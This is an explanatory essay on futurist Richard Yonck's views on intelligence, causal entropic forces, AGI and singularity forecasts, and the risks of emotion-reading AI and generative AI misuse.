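# Richard Yonck on artificial general intelligence, superintelligence and existential risk

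## Who Richard Yonck is and what he means by intelligence

Richard Yonck is an American futurist, science writer and consultant who has written two nonfiction books on the future of artificial intelligence. *Heart of the Machine* (2017) is about machines that read and respond to human emotion, and *Future Minds* (2020) is about the nature of intelligence and how it may develop. He came to the subject through writing. He produced science education programmes and magazine cover stories, wrote for *Scientific American*, and was contributing editor for AI at *The Futurist*. His firm, Intelligent Future Consulting, advises businesses on emerging technology.

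In 2025 Yonck published his first novel, *Mindstock*. According to the bookseller WOM's summary, its plot includes an emergent AGI that has begun to ask its own questions. The novel is poor evidence of what Yonck expects. In the 2026 podcast episode *The Mind at the End of the Universe with Richard Yonck*, he told Steve Fisher that he speculates freely in fiction but that going so far for a client would be irresponsible.

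### Futures in the plural

Futures studies is the systematic study of several possible futures, often through written scenarios, to help people choose and prepare. Yonck told Fisher that the field began after the Second World War in think tanks that served the American military. Planners there had to guess how far technology would have advanced by the time a large project was finished, and people such as Herman Kahn at RAND developed methods for this. Companies followed, including Shell, which Yonck said had already prepared scenarios when the first oil embargo came and got through it better than many of its competitors. Universities took up the subject later.

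Yonck told GeekWire that people misunderstand futurists' work in two nearly opposite ways. Some think nobody can know anything about the future, but the tides and the earth's orbit are very predictable, and planners can take into account the probabilities of less certain events. Others think there is a single fixed future that a good enough forecaster could predict. Futurists instead consider possible, probable and preferable futures. Preferable futures matter because people can act to bring them about. For example, a person in their twenties who starts saving for retirement is choosing a future and making it more likely. Readers who want a date or a percentage from Yonck will therefore often get a range of outcomes and some advice.

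*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Yonck disputes the term because he does not think human intelligence is general. *Superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field. An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback process in which AI improves AI, so that capability grows faster and faster. The *singularity* is the predicted point at which machine intelligence transforms human life so much that no one can forecast what follows. The inventor Ray Kurzweil dates it to 2045. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

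In Yonck's definition of the singularity, which Library Journal quoted in its review of *Future Minds*, self-improving computers produce a system that permanently outperforms "collective human cognition on multiple measures". This is more specific than Kurzweil's definition, and one could in principle check whether it had happened.

### Intelligence without the human yardstick

Yonck had wanted for about twenty years to write a book on what intelligence is. He objects that people usually start from themselves, look a little way out to other animals, and stop, even though humans are one small data point among the forms intelligence could take. His early examples in *Future Minds* are therefore an ant and "dumb rocks".

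Every creature, Yonck told Fisher, has exactly the intelligence it needs for its ecological niche. Humans happen to occupy what the psychologist Steven Pinker and others call the cognitive niche, in which an animal survives by thinking and so can cope with changes that come too fast for evolution. That niche gave people a good deal of flexibility, but it did not make other animals, such as ants, lesser versions of humans.

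Yonck also separates intelligence from consciousness, by which he means subjective experience. Seeing a colour feels like something to a person, while light striking a robot's sensor presumably feels like nothing to the robot. Nobody can observe another being's experience, and people can only guess that others have it from their similarity to themselves. Intelligence, however, can be observed in what a system does. Yonck can therefore ask how intelligent a cell or a machine is without first deciding whether it has an inner life, a question he doubts anyone could settle.

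In the book, Yonck considers several existing definitions of intelligence to work out what to look for in behaviour, but finds none of them adequate. Kurzweil defines it as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, describes it as achieving complex goals in complex environments. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they formalise as the agent's expected reward averaged over all computable environments. A remark often credited to Stephen Hawking defines it as the ability to adapt to change.

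The first three definitions share a problem, whatever weight Yonck gives it. They measure success at a goal, and someone has to supply the goal. This is awkward even for a robot vacuum cleaner. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues point out in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2022) that the designer might reward the weight of dust collected, its volume, or the energy saved, and each choice ranks machines differently. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) adds that defining intelligence as maximising external reward has been fruitful in AI research but biases the concept towards selfishness and short-sightedness. The Hawking remark avoids goals, but it would also count a thermostat as intelligent, because a thermostat adapts to change.

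Yonck settles on a definition from the physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross, who says that intelligence acts to maximise future freedom of action. The definition doesn't refer to goals or brains, and it comes with an equation.

### Causal entropic forcing

The equation is usually written

$$F = T\,\nabla S_\tau$$

and Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, set out the physics behind it. It is easiest to begin with $S_\tau$. Take a system in its present state and consider every path it might follow between now and some time $\tau$ ahead. Each path has a probability. The *causal path entropy* measures how widely the probability spreads over the paths:

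$$S_\tau = -k_B \int \Pr(\text{path} \mid \text{present state}) \,\ln \Pr(\text{path} \mid \text{present state})$$

The integral runs over all the paths, and $k_B$, Boltzmann's constant, only sets the units. If there are $N$ equally likely paths, the expression reduces to $k_B \ln N$, so a state with one possible future scores zero, and a state with eight equally likely futures scores three times as high as a state with two.

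The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the present state would raise this entropy fastest. $F$ is the resulting force, which pushes the system towards states that leave more paths open. A larger $T$ makes the force stronger. The paper calls $T$ the causal path temperature, but it is not a temperature in the ordinary sense. The horizon $\tau$ sets how far ahead the paths run, and the force disappears as $\tau$ shrinks to zero. The force also disappears if the system and its surroundings are fully deterministic, because then there is only one path to count.

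Ordinary physics has entropic forces. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its molecules have many more ways to be coiled than straight. Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced the arrangements available now with the paths available later. This is a large change, because a rubber band pulls back without any calculation of future paths. In the simulations, a computer calculated those paths and then applied the force.

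They tried it on four systems. In one, a particle in a two-dimensional box moved to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. In another, a cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it there. From that position, the pole can easily reach any other angle.

The remaining two imitated tests that researchers have given to chimpanzees, crows and elephants. In one, a large disk representing the animal could not fit into a tube that held a small disk. It knocked a second small disk into the tube, and the collision freed the one inside. In the other, two disks in separate compartments each had a handle on a shared string, and a target object came within reach only if both pulled at about the same time. A separate force acted on each disk. The disks lined up, pushed down together and brought the object in.

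Strikingly, no one had given the disks a goal, but the design of the puzzles partly explains the result. In both puzzles, the object starts out of reach of the disks under the force, and many new paths open up once they can reach it and knock it about. A designer who wanted a solution to coincide with a rise in path entropy would build puzzles much like these. The behaviour also appeared only when the force was strong compared with the system's own energies and the time horizon was longer than the system's natural time scale, such as the time the pole takes to fall through half a circle.

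### Does the force exist?

Hilbert Kappen, a physicist who works on control theory, published the most damaging criticism within the year. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the force should be exactly zero in the simpler examples. The entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. In these systems, each step consists of a predictable movement plus a random kick drawn from a bell curve, and the entropy of a bell curve depends on its width, not on where it is centred. If the curve has the same width everywhere, then every starting state has the same path entropy, so there is no entropy gradient to produce a force.

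Kappen considers some ways the 2013 paper's results might survive his objection. In continuous time the path entropy becomes infinite, and the natural fix is to measure it relative to some reference motion, which the paper does not specify. Absorbing walls would change the result, but they would then cause the whole effect, and the paper describes its walls as elastic. The proof no longer holds if part of the system is hidden, so the results might still stand for the tool and cooperation puzzles, though not for the particle or the pole.

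The disagreement seems to depend on how walls are treated, at least for the box. Wissner-Gross and Freer's derivation assigns probability zero to any path that leaves the permitted region. If their program dropped such paths, a particle near a wall would have fewer futures than one in the middle, which would produce the push towards the centre. If the paths bounced back instead, Kappen's argument holds. Wissner-Gross and Freer appear not to have published a reply.

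Other objections were less serious. The physicist Enrique Canessa says in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): "Causal Entropic Forces"* (Canessa, 2013) that the main relations had appeared in his own work a decade earlier, and calls the claim about maximising future paths "only partially true". The science writer Philip Ball defended the paper as a legitimate "what if" exercise of a kind physicists often carry out. But in *Stuck in the middle again*, Ball (2013) was much less impressed by the promotional video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up, according to which its software could earn money trading stocks. He wondered whether the software had made any money or had only done passably in a simple simulation of a market.

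Yonck needs the idea that intelligence keeps options open, which can hold even if one equation fails. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues built simulated agents on a related principle. Their agents seek variety in their own future actions as well as in the states that follow, and because some places offer more actions than others, the quantity they maximise does differ from state to state. They put one such agent in a world of four rooms, each with a little food, where every step used energy. It stored up energy and roamed through all four rooms. An agent that maximised food spent most of its time beside one food source, and one that moved at random died early. When the roaming agent ran low on energy, it went straight to the food, although nobody had programmed it to value food. So a drive to keep future options open can produce behaviour that looks purposeful, without the disputed force.

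Alex Kiefer, a researcher at the AI company VERSES, argues in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) that agents of this sort seem goal-directed only because a survival instinct is already implicit in the way the model divides the world into actions and states. Wissner-Gross's favourite illustration also assumes a goal. He told the website io9, in *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, that the best Go programs choose the move that preserves the greatest fraction of possible wins. A program that instead kept as many continuations open as it could, including lost games, would play badly. Freedom of action is probably a large part of what intelligence secures, but it is doubtful that it can replace goals in the definition.

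### From the Big Bang to minds

Yonck wants a definition this general because *Future Minds* (2020) uses the frame of Big History, which places human history within the history of the universe since the Big Bang. He told Fisher that he was struck by a recurring pattern of rising complexity in small pockets of the cosmos, such as a cell, a brain or a whole biome. Each stage builds on the last, first in the chemistry that preceded life and then in life itself. The publisher's description of the book asks whether intelligence might be "an inevitability, an underlying property of the universe". In the later chapters, according to Library Journal's summary, people and benign AIs draw energy from quasars and black holes.

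Wissner-Gross's definition fits this story better than any of its rivals because it refers only to systems and the paths open to them. It can therefore apply, at least in principle, to simple matter, brains and machines, whereas a definition based on goals hardly applies before there are creatures to have them. Under Wissner-Gross's definition, intelligence looks like a late stage of the same process that made cells.

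Only part of this is settled physics. The second law of thermodynamics holds that the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. Yonck overstates the puzzle when he describes pockets of complexity as developing "against all odds" in a universe that tears complexity apart. The earth is not isolated, because it takes in concentrated energy from the sun and sheds it as diffuse heat. Thermodynamics permits living things to build up order locally as long as they export more disorder than they remove, just as a refrigerator cools its contents by heating the kitchen.

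It does not follow that the universe favours them, let alone that it favours minds. Causal path entropy does not show this either. The second law concerns a system's current state, while path entropy concerns its possible futures, and no known law makes ordinary matter increase its path entropy. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested only that such forces "might be used" as the basis for a general and "potentially universal" model of adaptive behaviour. The further claim that intelligence is an underlying property of the universe is speculation, though the publisher does phrase it as a question.

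Physicists have not agreed on what to measure either, and two papers from 2026 propose different quantities, neither of which is freedom of action. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* measures how much a system raises the probability of unlikely but permissible futures, and it requires the system to have a model of the world that includes itself. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* divides the useful work a system does on its surroundings by the amount of information it irreversibly processes.

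There is also some tension between two of Yonck's views of intelligence. He holds that every creature has exactly the intelligence its niche demands, which would mean that minds differ in kind and that it makes little sense to rank them. But he also treats intelligence as the power to keep future options open, which puts all minds on a single scale where the strength and time horizon of that power could in principle be compared. People rank well above ants on that scale, and a machine could rank above people whether or not its intelligence resembled theirs.

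## Why he doubts AGI, language models and a dated singularity

Yonck's account of intelligence allows for a machine more intelligent than people, but he doubts that present methods will soon produce one or that anybody can name the year. He made this case in an interview with Fisher, whose date matters because AI improved a great deal in the months that followed. Yonck mentions that a company founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun had announced its first funding that day. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported the funding on 10 March 2026, so he and Fisher probably spoke on or around that date.

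The interview transcript is also machine-generated. It gives LeCun's name as "John Lacoon" and the funding as 1.3 billion, where Bloomberg has 1.03 billion dollars. It quotes Yonck as dating Kurzweil's singularity to 2044, a year too early. The speaker may have made some of these mistakes himself, so individual words in the transcript aren't very reliable, but the main claims are clear enough.

### The quarrel over the name

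Yonck told Fisher that "there is no AGI". He said people usually use "general intelligence" to mean human intelligence, which suits one niche and isn't general. Bats and dolphins find their way by echolocation, which people can only imagine by analogy with sight and hearing. In *Questioning Our Assumptions About the Future of AI*, an essay from about 2023 for the Association of Professional Futurists (APF), Yonck adds that biases keep people from making the best use of even the abilities they have.

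In the essay, Yonck also argues on engineering grounds that a system built for one task tends to do it faster and better than one that must handle many, and that each added skill makes a system somewhat less efficient. People build technology as a tool, so he sees little sense in "hobbling it" until it copies the human range of skills. He isn't sure such a copy is possible, since biological and machine intelligence have such different origins.

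Most people who use the term could accept nearly all of this. *What Artificial General Intelligence Could Mean For Our Future* (Science Friday, 2025) describes AGI as technology that can meet or outperform human capabilities on any number of tasks. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines it as a system about as capable as a human across a wide range of domains. Neither definition requires a mind that can do everything, because "general" here means broad, as it does in "general practitioner", a doctor who isn't expected to perform brain surgery. Yonck's argument shows at most that the label is badly chosen, and gives no reason to think that a machine with human breadth is impossible or far away.

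The better point in the complaint is that if minds have different profiles, a machine won't reach the human level at everything at once, so the date of AGI's arrival will depend on which tasks one counts. Yonck comes close to this in the APF essay. He notes that surveys of experts had tended to put AGI between the middle and the end of the century, with outliers from a few years to never, and comments that the date would depend heavily on the definition.

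An uneven profile is not obviously reassuring, though. To improve AI, a machine has to be good at AI research, but it doesn't have to navigate like a bat or comfort a child. Hastings-Woodhouse cites one researcher's remark that AI research might be the only thing people need to automate to reach superintelligence. Someone who takes Yonck's niches seriously should find this easier to believe, because they have already given up the assumption that a machine must first become humanlike.

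### Are language models a dead end?

Yonck's claim about method is easier to test. He told Fisher that the large language model is eventually a dead end "in and of itself" and can't lead to superintelligence. He also said that AI would keep getting "crazy better" but had a long way to go before it was as smart as a person.

Yonck gives two reasons for his doubts about language models. He says they only use statistics to reflect what people have put on the web over thirty years, which is a small subset of human intelligence. He likes to call them "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. He also says AI has none of the experience of a child, who feels warmth and hears sounds even before birth, then moves about, picks up an intuitive physics and learns how to get on with other people.

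He expects progress to come from other approaches, and he spoke respectfully of LeCun's. LeCun led Meta's AI research group for more than a decade and started AMI Labs shortly after leaving, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun's new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026).

EDB's *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup* explains that the company trains its models mainly on visual material so that they learn how the real world behaves. The company aims to build a system that predicts how a situation will develop and what an action will lead to, then uses those predictions to plan. This ability is close to what Yonck says a child acquires. In March 2026 the company was less than three months old, and the system was still a goal.

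His description of language models, however, was out of date when he gave it. It had hardly changed since the 2023 essay, which also calls them a mirror, but developers had since changed how they train the models. Willison quotes an explanation of how the Chinese company DeepSeek turned a text-prediction model into R1, a model for hard reasoning problems. Engineers give the model difficult problems, then train it to do more of whatever it did when it got one right and less of whatever it did when it got one wrong. This method, reinforcement learning, rewards a correct answer whether or not any person would have written it.

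Training of this general kind can make a system better than its human teachers. Hastings-Woodhouse recalls that a version of DeepMind's AlphaGo took only days of playing against itself to become superhuman at Go, a game whose skills people had developed over generations. Current language systems can also use tools, for example by running a program, detecting that it failed and trying something else. This is a kind of experience, though not the bodily kind Yonck has in mind.

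The results of late 2026 are hard to reconcile with the image of a mirror. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October, with a version for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard, which means that no fast method exists unless one exists for a huge family of notoriously difficult problems. According to Aaronson's post, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction.

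Seven weeks later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have Lean versions, as Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas are identical except that the determinant has some minus signs where the permanent has only plus signs. A computer can find the determinant with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. According to the new proofs, the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

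Nobody had put these proofs on the web for a model to reflect. The models no doubt recombined human mathematics, as a defender of Yonck could reply, but mathematicians do that too, and Yonck grants in the APF essay that many people produce their work by amalgamating what came before. If recombination can settle a question that specialists failed to settle for decades, we can't infer a limit on what models can do from the fact that they recombine. Yonck also told Fisher that in a partnership of people and AI, people would bring the creativity and intuition. A machine's proof that rests on a new construction doesn't fit that division of labour.

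Results in AI research cast doubt on it too. In *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models choose experiments, which is a good part of what people mean by a researcher's intuition. On eight open-ended research tasks, a model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Eight tasks are a small sample of research, though, and earlier results on a different test were more mixed. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a November 2024 study in which models beat human experts at AI research tasks over two hours but did worse than them over eight.

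Yonck's point about bodies has held up better. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Evidently a system can gain some control of a body without learning through physical experience as a child does, which is more than one would expect from the interview. But it still often failed, and a simulation leaves out much of what makes a real kitchen difficult. The test doesn't settle whether language models can reach human dexterity or will need training more like LeCun's.

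Yonck's remaining claim is that language models can't reach superintelligence "in and of itself", and its significance depends on what he means by that phrase. If he means a network that has only learned to predict text, he may well be right, but leading developers no longer rely on such networks, so the claim has little bearing on what they will build. If he also means models with reward training and tools, he is making a substantive prediction. The evidence since March counts against that prediction but doesn't refute it, because no system yet greatly exceeds the best people in almost every field.

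In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Nicholas Carlini argues for wide margins of error on this question. Carlini wrote that the current approach was working and had shown no sign of slowing, but that something could still break or prove harder than expected. In a passage that Willison quotes, Carlini admits to having "no earthly idea" what the limit will be. Yonck does name a limit, physical experience, and this is the part of his case to watch because it can be tested.

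### The knee of the curve

Yonck doubts the date because of how exponential growth works. The "knee" of an exponential curve is where it seems to turn from nearly flat to nearly vertical, and writers on the singularity often put it in the present or just ahead. Yonck told Fisher that people are "always in the knee of the curve". Change is always faster than it used to be, so one could say that humanity is always in the middle of a singularity, always about to reach one, or never going to reach one.

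Arithmetic supports him, because the apparent knee in an exponential curve depends on where the graph ends. Suppose that computing power doubles every two years. It then grows by a factor of $2^5 = 32$ every decade, whether the decade begins in 1960 or 2020. On a graph with a linear scale that ends in 2026, the curve in 2016 is at 1/32 of its final height, or about 3 per cent, so it looks flat until about 2016 and then rises steeply. If the graph ends in 2046 instead, the same curve looks flat until about 2036, and the 2026 level, which was the top of the first graph, is only about a thousandth of the final height.

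Kurzweil's own evidence supports this. He told Science Friday that computing had followed "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph" for 81 years, as engineers moved from relays to transistors to integrated circuits. On a logarithmic graph, each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so exponential growth appears as a straight line, which has no knee. In the same interview he kept to 2045 as his date for the singularity.

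The date must therefore come from choosing a level for the curve to reach, and Kurzweil has been surprisingly inconsistent about that level. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI. The publisher's description of his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* gives a millionfold increase by the same year. The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, or about ten doublings. At one doubling every two years, they should be twenty years apart. Kurzweil's record of predictions doesn't settle the matter either. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he scored his own predictions at 86 per cent accurate in 2010, and some independent estimates were much lower.

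The shape of an exponential therefore can't supply a date, and a date based on a chosen level is only as good as the choice of level. But the mathematician I. J. Good made the best-known argument for an intelligence explosion in the 1960s without starting from a trend in computing. Vernor Vinge quotes him in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. One reader, commenting on an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, similarly accepts that no point on the curve is special as a rate, but says that the singularity was never really about rate.

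A simple equation shows the difference. Let $I$ stand for the capability of AI. In exponential growth, capability rises in proportion to its present level, $dI/dt = I$, and every doubling takes the same time. Now suppose that a system twice as capable also improves twice as fast in percentage terms. Then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I^2$$

To solve this, look at $1/I$. It falls at a constant rate of 1 per unit of time, so if $I$ starts at 1, then $1/I = 1 - t$, and

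$$I = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

At $t = 1$ the formula divides by zero and capability becomes infinite. The times at which $I$ reaches each level under the two rules are:

| Capability $I$ | Time if $dI/dt = I$ | Time if $dI/dt = I^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 0.875 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 0.9375 |

In the right-hand column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into one unit of time. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Its date depends on the growth itself, not on how the graph is drawn, so Yonck's argument about the knee doesn't apply to it.

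No real machine becomes infinitely capable, so the equation must fail somewhere before $t = 1$. It might also be wrong from the start. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the growth could follow $dI/dt = \sqrt{I}$, which gives $I = (1 + t/2)^2$. AI would still improve AI, but each doubling would take longer than the one before. The outcome depends on whether better AI finds improvements faster than the remaining ones become harder to find.

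Hastings-Woodhouse gives arguments on both sides. Training a model takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, so a company that had trained one automated researcher could run many copies. The time it takes to build data centres might then limit progress, but better algorithms can get more out of existing machines. One investigation estimated that AI would go from human level to vastly superhuman at AI research in less than a year. The researcher Paul Christiano thinks a runaway process is possible but a slow increase is more likely.

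In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' efficiency at choosing experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which would mean a 16-fold increase in a year if it continued. That is very fast, but a constant doubling time is still exponential growth. In explosive growth, the doubling time itself would keep shrinking, and ten months is too short to show whether that is happening.

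### Motives and forecasts

Yonck is also cautious about forecasters because, as he told Fisher, people tend to believe that their own time is the most important in history. He thinks this is why apocalyptic movements keep recurring. He partly includes himself, since he believes "to a pretty significant degree" that the present is a turning point, though he tries to temper the belief. As a boy he noticed that inventions seemed to arrive ever faster, but he later suspected that the people who compile lists of inventions pay more attention to recent ones.

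That suspicion is a good reason to distrust curves drawn from lists of great inventions. It is a weaker reason to distrust a measured quantity such as computing power, and no reason to distrust a proof that a program has checked. People's habit of overrating their own age also doesn't mean that no age is exceptional. It means one should start with lower odds that a given age is exceptional, then adjust them using evidence about that age.

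Yonck says the leaders of AI companies promote a narrative in which they are building the most important thing ever and must build it themselves to save the world. He says inventors have often thought this way, and he leaves open how far the executives believe the narrative and how far they use it. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, goes further in Noema's *The politics of superintelligence* (2025). Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* reports his view that forecasts of superintelligence come from "particular corridors of power" and have little to do with scientific consensus. O'Sullivan argues that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it.

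This may explain why the story spreads, but it has little bearing on whether the story is true. If an executive would announce that superintelligence was near whether or not it was, the announcement makes the forecast neither more nor less likely.

Forecasts from people outside the AI companies carry more weight here. Hastings-Woodhouse also advises treating insiders' predictions sceptically, but notes that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, thought in 2025 that superintelligence could come within about five years. In a large 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, 53 per cent thought an intelligence explosion was at least as likely as not. The survey defined this as AI automating most research and so making technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

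Hastings-Woodhouse was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI and so has its own interest in the debate. The article reports that company insiders commonly expected superintelligence within two or three years, while the median guess among machine learning researchers in general was a couple of decades. The insiders' self-interest could explain this gap, but so could their knowledge of unreleased models.

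Yonck also applies the point unevenly. LeCun had just raised over a billion dollars on the promise of technology that copes with the real world better than products like ChatGPT, so he has a financial interest in the view that language models aren't enough. Yonck rightly treats that view as the judgement of a respected scientist. Rival executives' forecasts deserve to be judged the same way, on their reasons and results. Yonck makes a similar point in *Challenging Our Narratives About the Future of Work*, where he writes that everyone, futurists included, tends to get stuck in certain narratives.

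### From *Future Minds* to 2026

Yonck doesn't seem to have changed his mind about the singularity. He has consistently expected a long wait, though the evidence for one has become weaker. The literary agency Mohrbooks advertised *Heart of the Machine* with the statement that machine intelligence "inevitably surpasses our own", but the wording is the agency's. In the 2023 APF essay, Yonck wrote that superintelligence and machine uprisings would "likely remain distant concerns for some time to come". In 2026 he told Fisher that AI wouldn't do everything its promoters promise "for decades, probably".

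His description of the singularity did change. *Future Minds* defines it as machines permanently exceeding the level of humanity's collective thinking. A steadily rising curve can cross a level in a particular year even if it has no knee. By 2026 he was suggesting that the singularity might always be under way or never be reached, which makes sense only if the word refers to a feeling of acceleration. The older definition is more useful because the argument about the knee does not weaken it.

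## The dangers Yonck describes

Yonck expects superintelligence to be a long way off, and most of the dangers he describes don't require it. They come from people using AI on other people. This is clearest in *Heart of the Machine*, his book on emotion and machines, a field computer scientists call *affective computing*.

### How a machine reads a mood

In *Building Our Emotionally Intelligent Future*, an article published by American Mensa in early 2017, Yonck describes how Rosalind Picard, an electrical engineer at MIT, founded the field of affective computing in the mid-1990s to solve an engineering problem. AI systems kept failing in unexpected conditions, and Picard came to think that they lacked a way to direct their attention. She found that emotion plays a part in many of the processes that direct attention and form memories in people. She concluded that computers needed something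 similar to make some things matter more than others.

Detecting a user's emotion is a more limited task. A camera, microphone or wearable sensor records the person's expression, tone of voice or skin conductance, which rises with sweating. A program trained on many examples then estimates the emotion from that signal. Yonck points out that the machine doesn't have to feel anything to do this.

Yonck looked further ahead in *Future Reflections on the Developing Emotion Economy*, a guest post for the emotion-AI company Affectiva. He expected sensors woven into clothes to record how a person stands and walks, and software to compare this with profiles of that person and of people in general. Linked cameras and sensors could do something similar across a city, and machines could eventually read body language as well as people do, or better.

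Yonck has high hopes for such machines in care and teaching. Japan, which has many old people and relatively few workers, was funding research on robots that could do physical work in hospitals, help with physiotherapy and keep lonely people company. Library Journal's review of the book mentions robotic animals that comfort people with dementia. For teaching, Yonck cites a study in which students scored better with a physical robot tutor than with a voice, an on-screen character or no tutor. This supports giving a tutor a body, but it doesn't show that students learn better when the tutor reads their emotions.

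### Surveillance and manipulation

Yonck fears manipulation because he believes, as he writes in the Mensa article, that emotions influence people well before the deliberate reasoning of the prefrontal cortex, and that they can alter decisions, perceptions and memories. Someone who can detect and change a person's mood can therefore influence a choice before the person starts to think about it. A good salesperson does this too, but only to one customer at a time, whereas Yonck describes the new threats to privacy, autonomy and free will as "automated" and "programmable".

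A press notice on the literary agency Mohrbooks' page for the book gives Yonck's example of a shop that analyses a customer's posture and expression, looks up their past purchases, and shows them pictures of themselves wearing things they will probably like. Police and intelligence agencies want to detect criminal intent as early as possible. The benefit and harm of this are hard to separate, because a system can't pick out a few dangerous people in a crowd without examining everyone else. The publisher's description warns of extreme forms of both uses, with advanced surveillance and "a method of mass control".

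Some of this soon happened. According to the nonprofit Partnership on AI, shops used AI estimates of shoppers' moods to choose which advertisements to display, schools tried to measure students' joy, and employers assessed job applicants' moods in automated video interviews. Unlike shoppers, students and applicants can't easily walk away. *Scientific American* describes another harm, which Yonck's shop example leaves out. Staff might ignore or follow a customer whom the system has flagged as short of money.

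Yonck took the "widespread commonality" of facial expressions for granted, but the Partnership also reports a widely cited review by Barrett and colleagues, who questioned whether expressions are universal and found insurmountable difficulties in reliably inferring specific emotions from pictures of faces. If the review is right, a shop will often misjudge its customers and manipulate them less skillfully than he feared. Surveillance could be worse, though, because a police system that mistook fear for guilt would single out innocent people. Personal profiles might improve accuracy, since a frown can mean anger in one person and concentration in another, but building them would require watching people even more closely.

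Yonck wants the industry to set careful standards early. He points out that the internet's architects made assumptions about trust that failed as the network grew and became commercial, which left some of today's security holes. He is less enthusiastic about laws. In the Affectiva post he worries about "regulation overreach", and adds that nobody is likely to block the technology entirely because someone somewhere will develop it. That may be true, but governments can still control how people use it, for example by forbidding employers to score applicants' moods. Yonck also had some ties to the industry he was assessing. The post appeared on Affectiva's blog, and the company's co-founder, Rana el Kaliouby, wrote the foreword to the paperback of his book.

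### What reviewers made of the book

In a New York Times review, *How we'll end up merging with our technology*, Kurzweil (2017) called Yonck "a sure-footed guide" and agreed that emotion is central to intelligence. The neurologist Richard Cytowic was much less impressed, complaining in the New York Journal of Books that Yonck repeatedly presents decades-old research as new. Picard's book *Affective Computing* came out in 1997, for example, yet Yonck still called the field "relatively new" twenty years later. Cytowic also found the book rambling and thought its future sounded too much like *The Jetsons*, a 1960s cartoon about a family with a robot maid.

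Early humans passed on the skill of making stone tools for about three million years, mostly without language, and Yonck thinks emotional expression made this possible. Of the two reviewers, Kurzweil thought Yonck made a strong case, but Cytowic thought there was nothing to marvel at, because people can obviously have physical know-how without words.

Cytowic's complaint about old research is fair, but it doesn't make the dangers less real. His main example of a factual error is weaker. He calls it incorrect, "if not absurd", to write that people still struggle to define emotions or account for them, but specialists were still arguing about something as basic as what a face reveals. He also asks why anyone listens to futurists when they are so often wrong, but Yonck was right at least about shops that read moods.

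### Misuse of generative AI

A week after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, GeekWire asked people in Seattle's technology industry about it. Several investors and founders discussed companies that could be built on it. Yonck agreed that it had business uses but was concerned about deliberate misuse, including "multimodal deepfakes" and other automated cybercrime. A deepfake is a fabricated image or recording of a real person, and a multimodal one might combine a copied voice with a moving face. Yonck's short comment didn't explain how AI would help criminals, but the main change is probably that fraud takes less work. A fraudster who once had to write every message and make every call can leave both to a program and target thousands of people.

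He also named two harms that no one would intend. Information and the way people express it could converge "on the mean", and people could lose the ability to write through lack of practice. The first might happen if millions of people asked the same few systems for help with their prose and accepted the most typical phrasing. Both would probably happen too slowly for people to notice.

### Work and digital serfdom

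In the 2026 interview, Yonck told Fisher that AI might displace workers quickly and repeatedly. Employers would automate tasks and dismiss staff, although automation would also relieve people of laborious and repetitive work. He was especially worried about how fast skills could go out of date. A 45-year-old with a family and a mortgage can't easily go back to university, and the field might be gone by the time they graduate.

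Suppose a trade takes two years of full-time study to learn. If the skill then stays useful for ten years, a worker spends a sixth of their time in training, but that rises to two fifths if it stays useful for only three.

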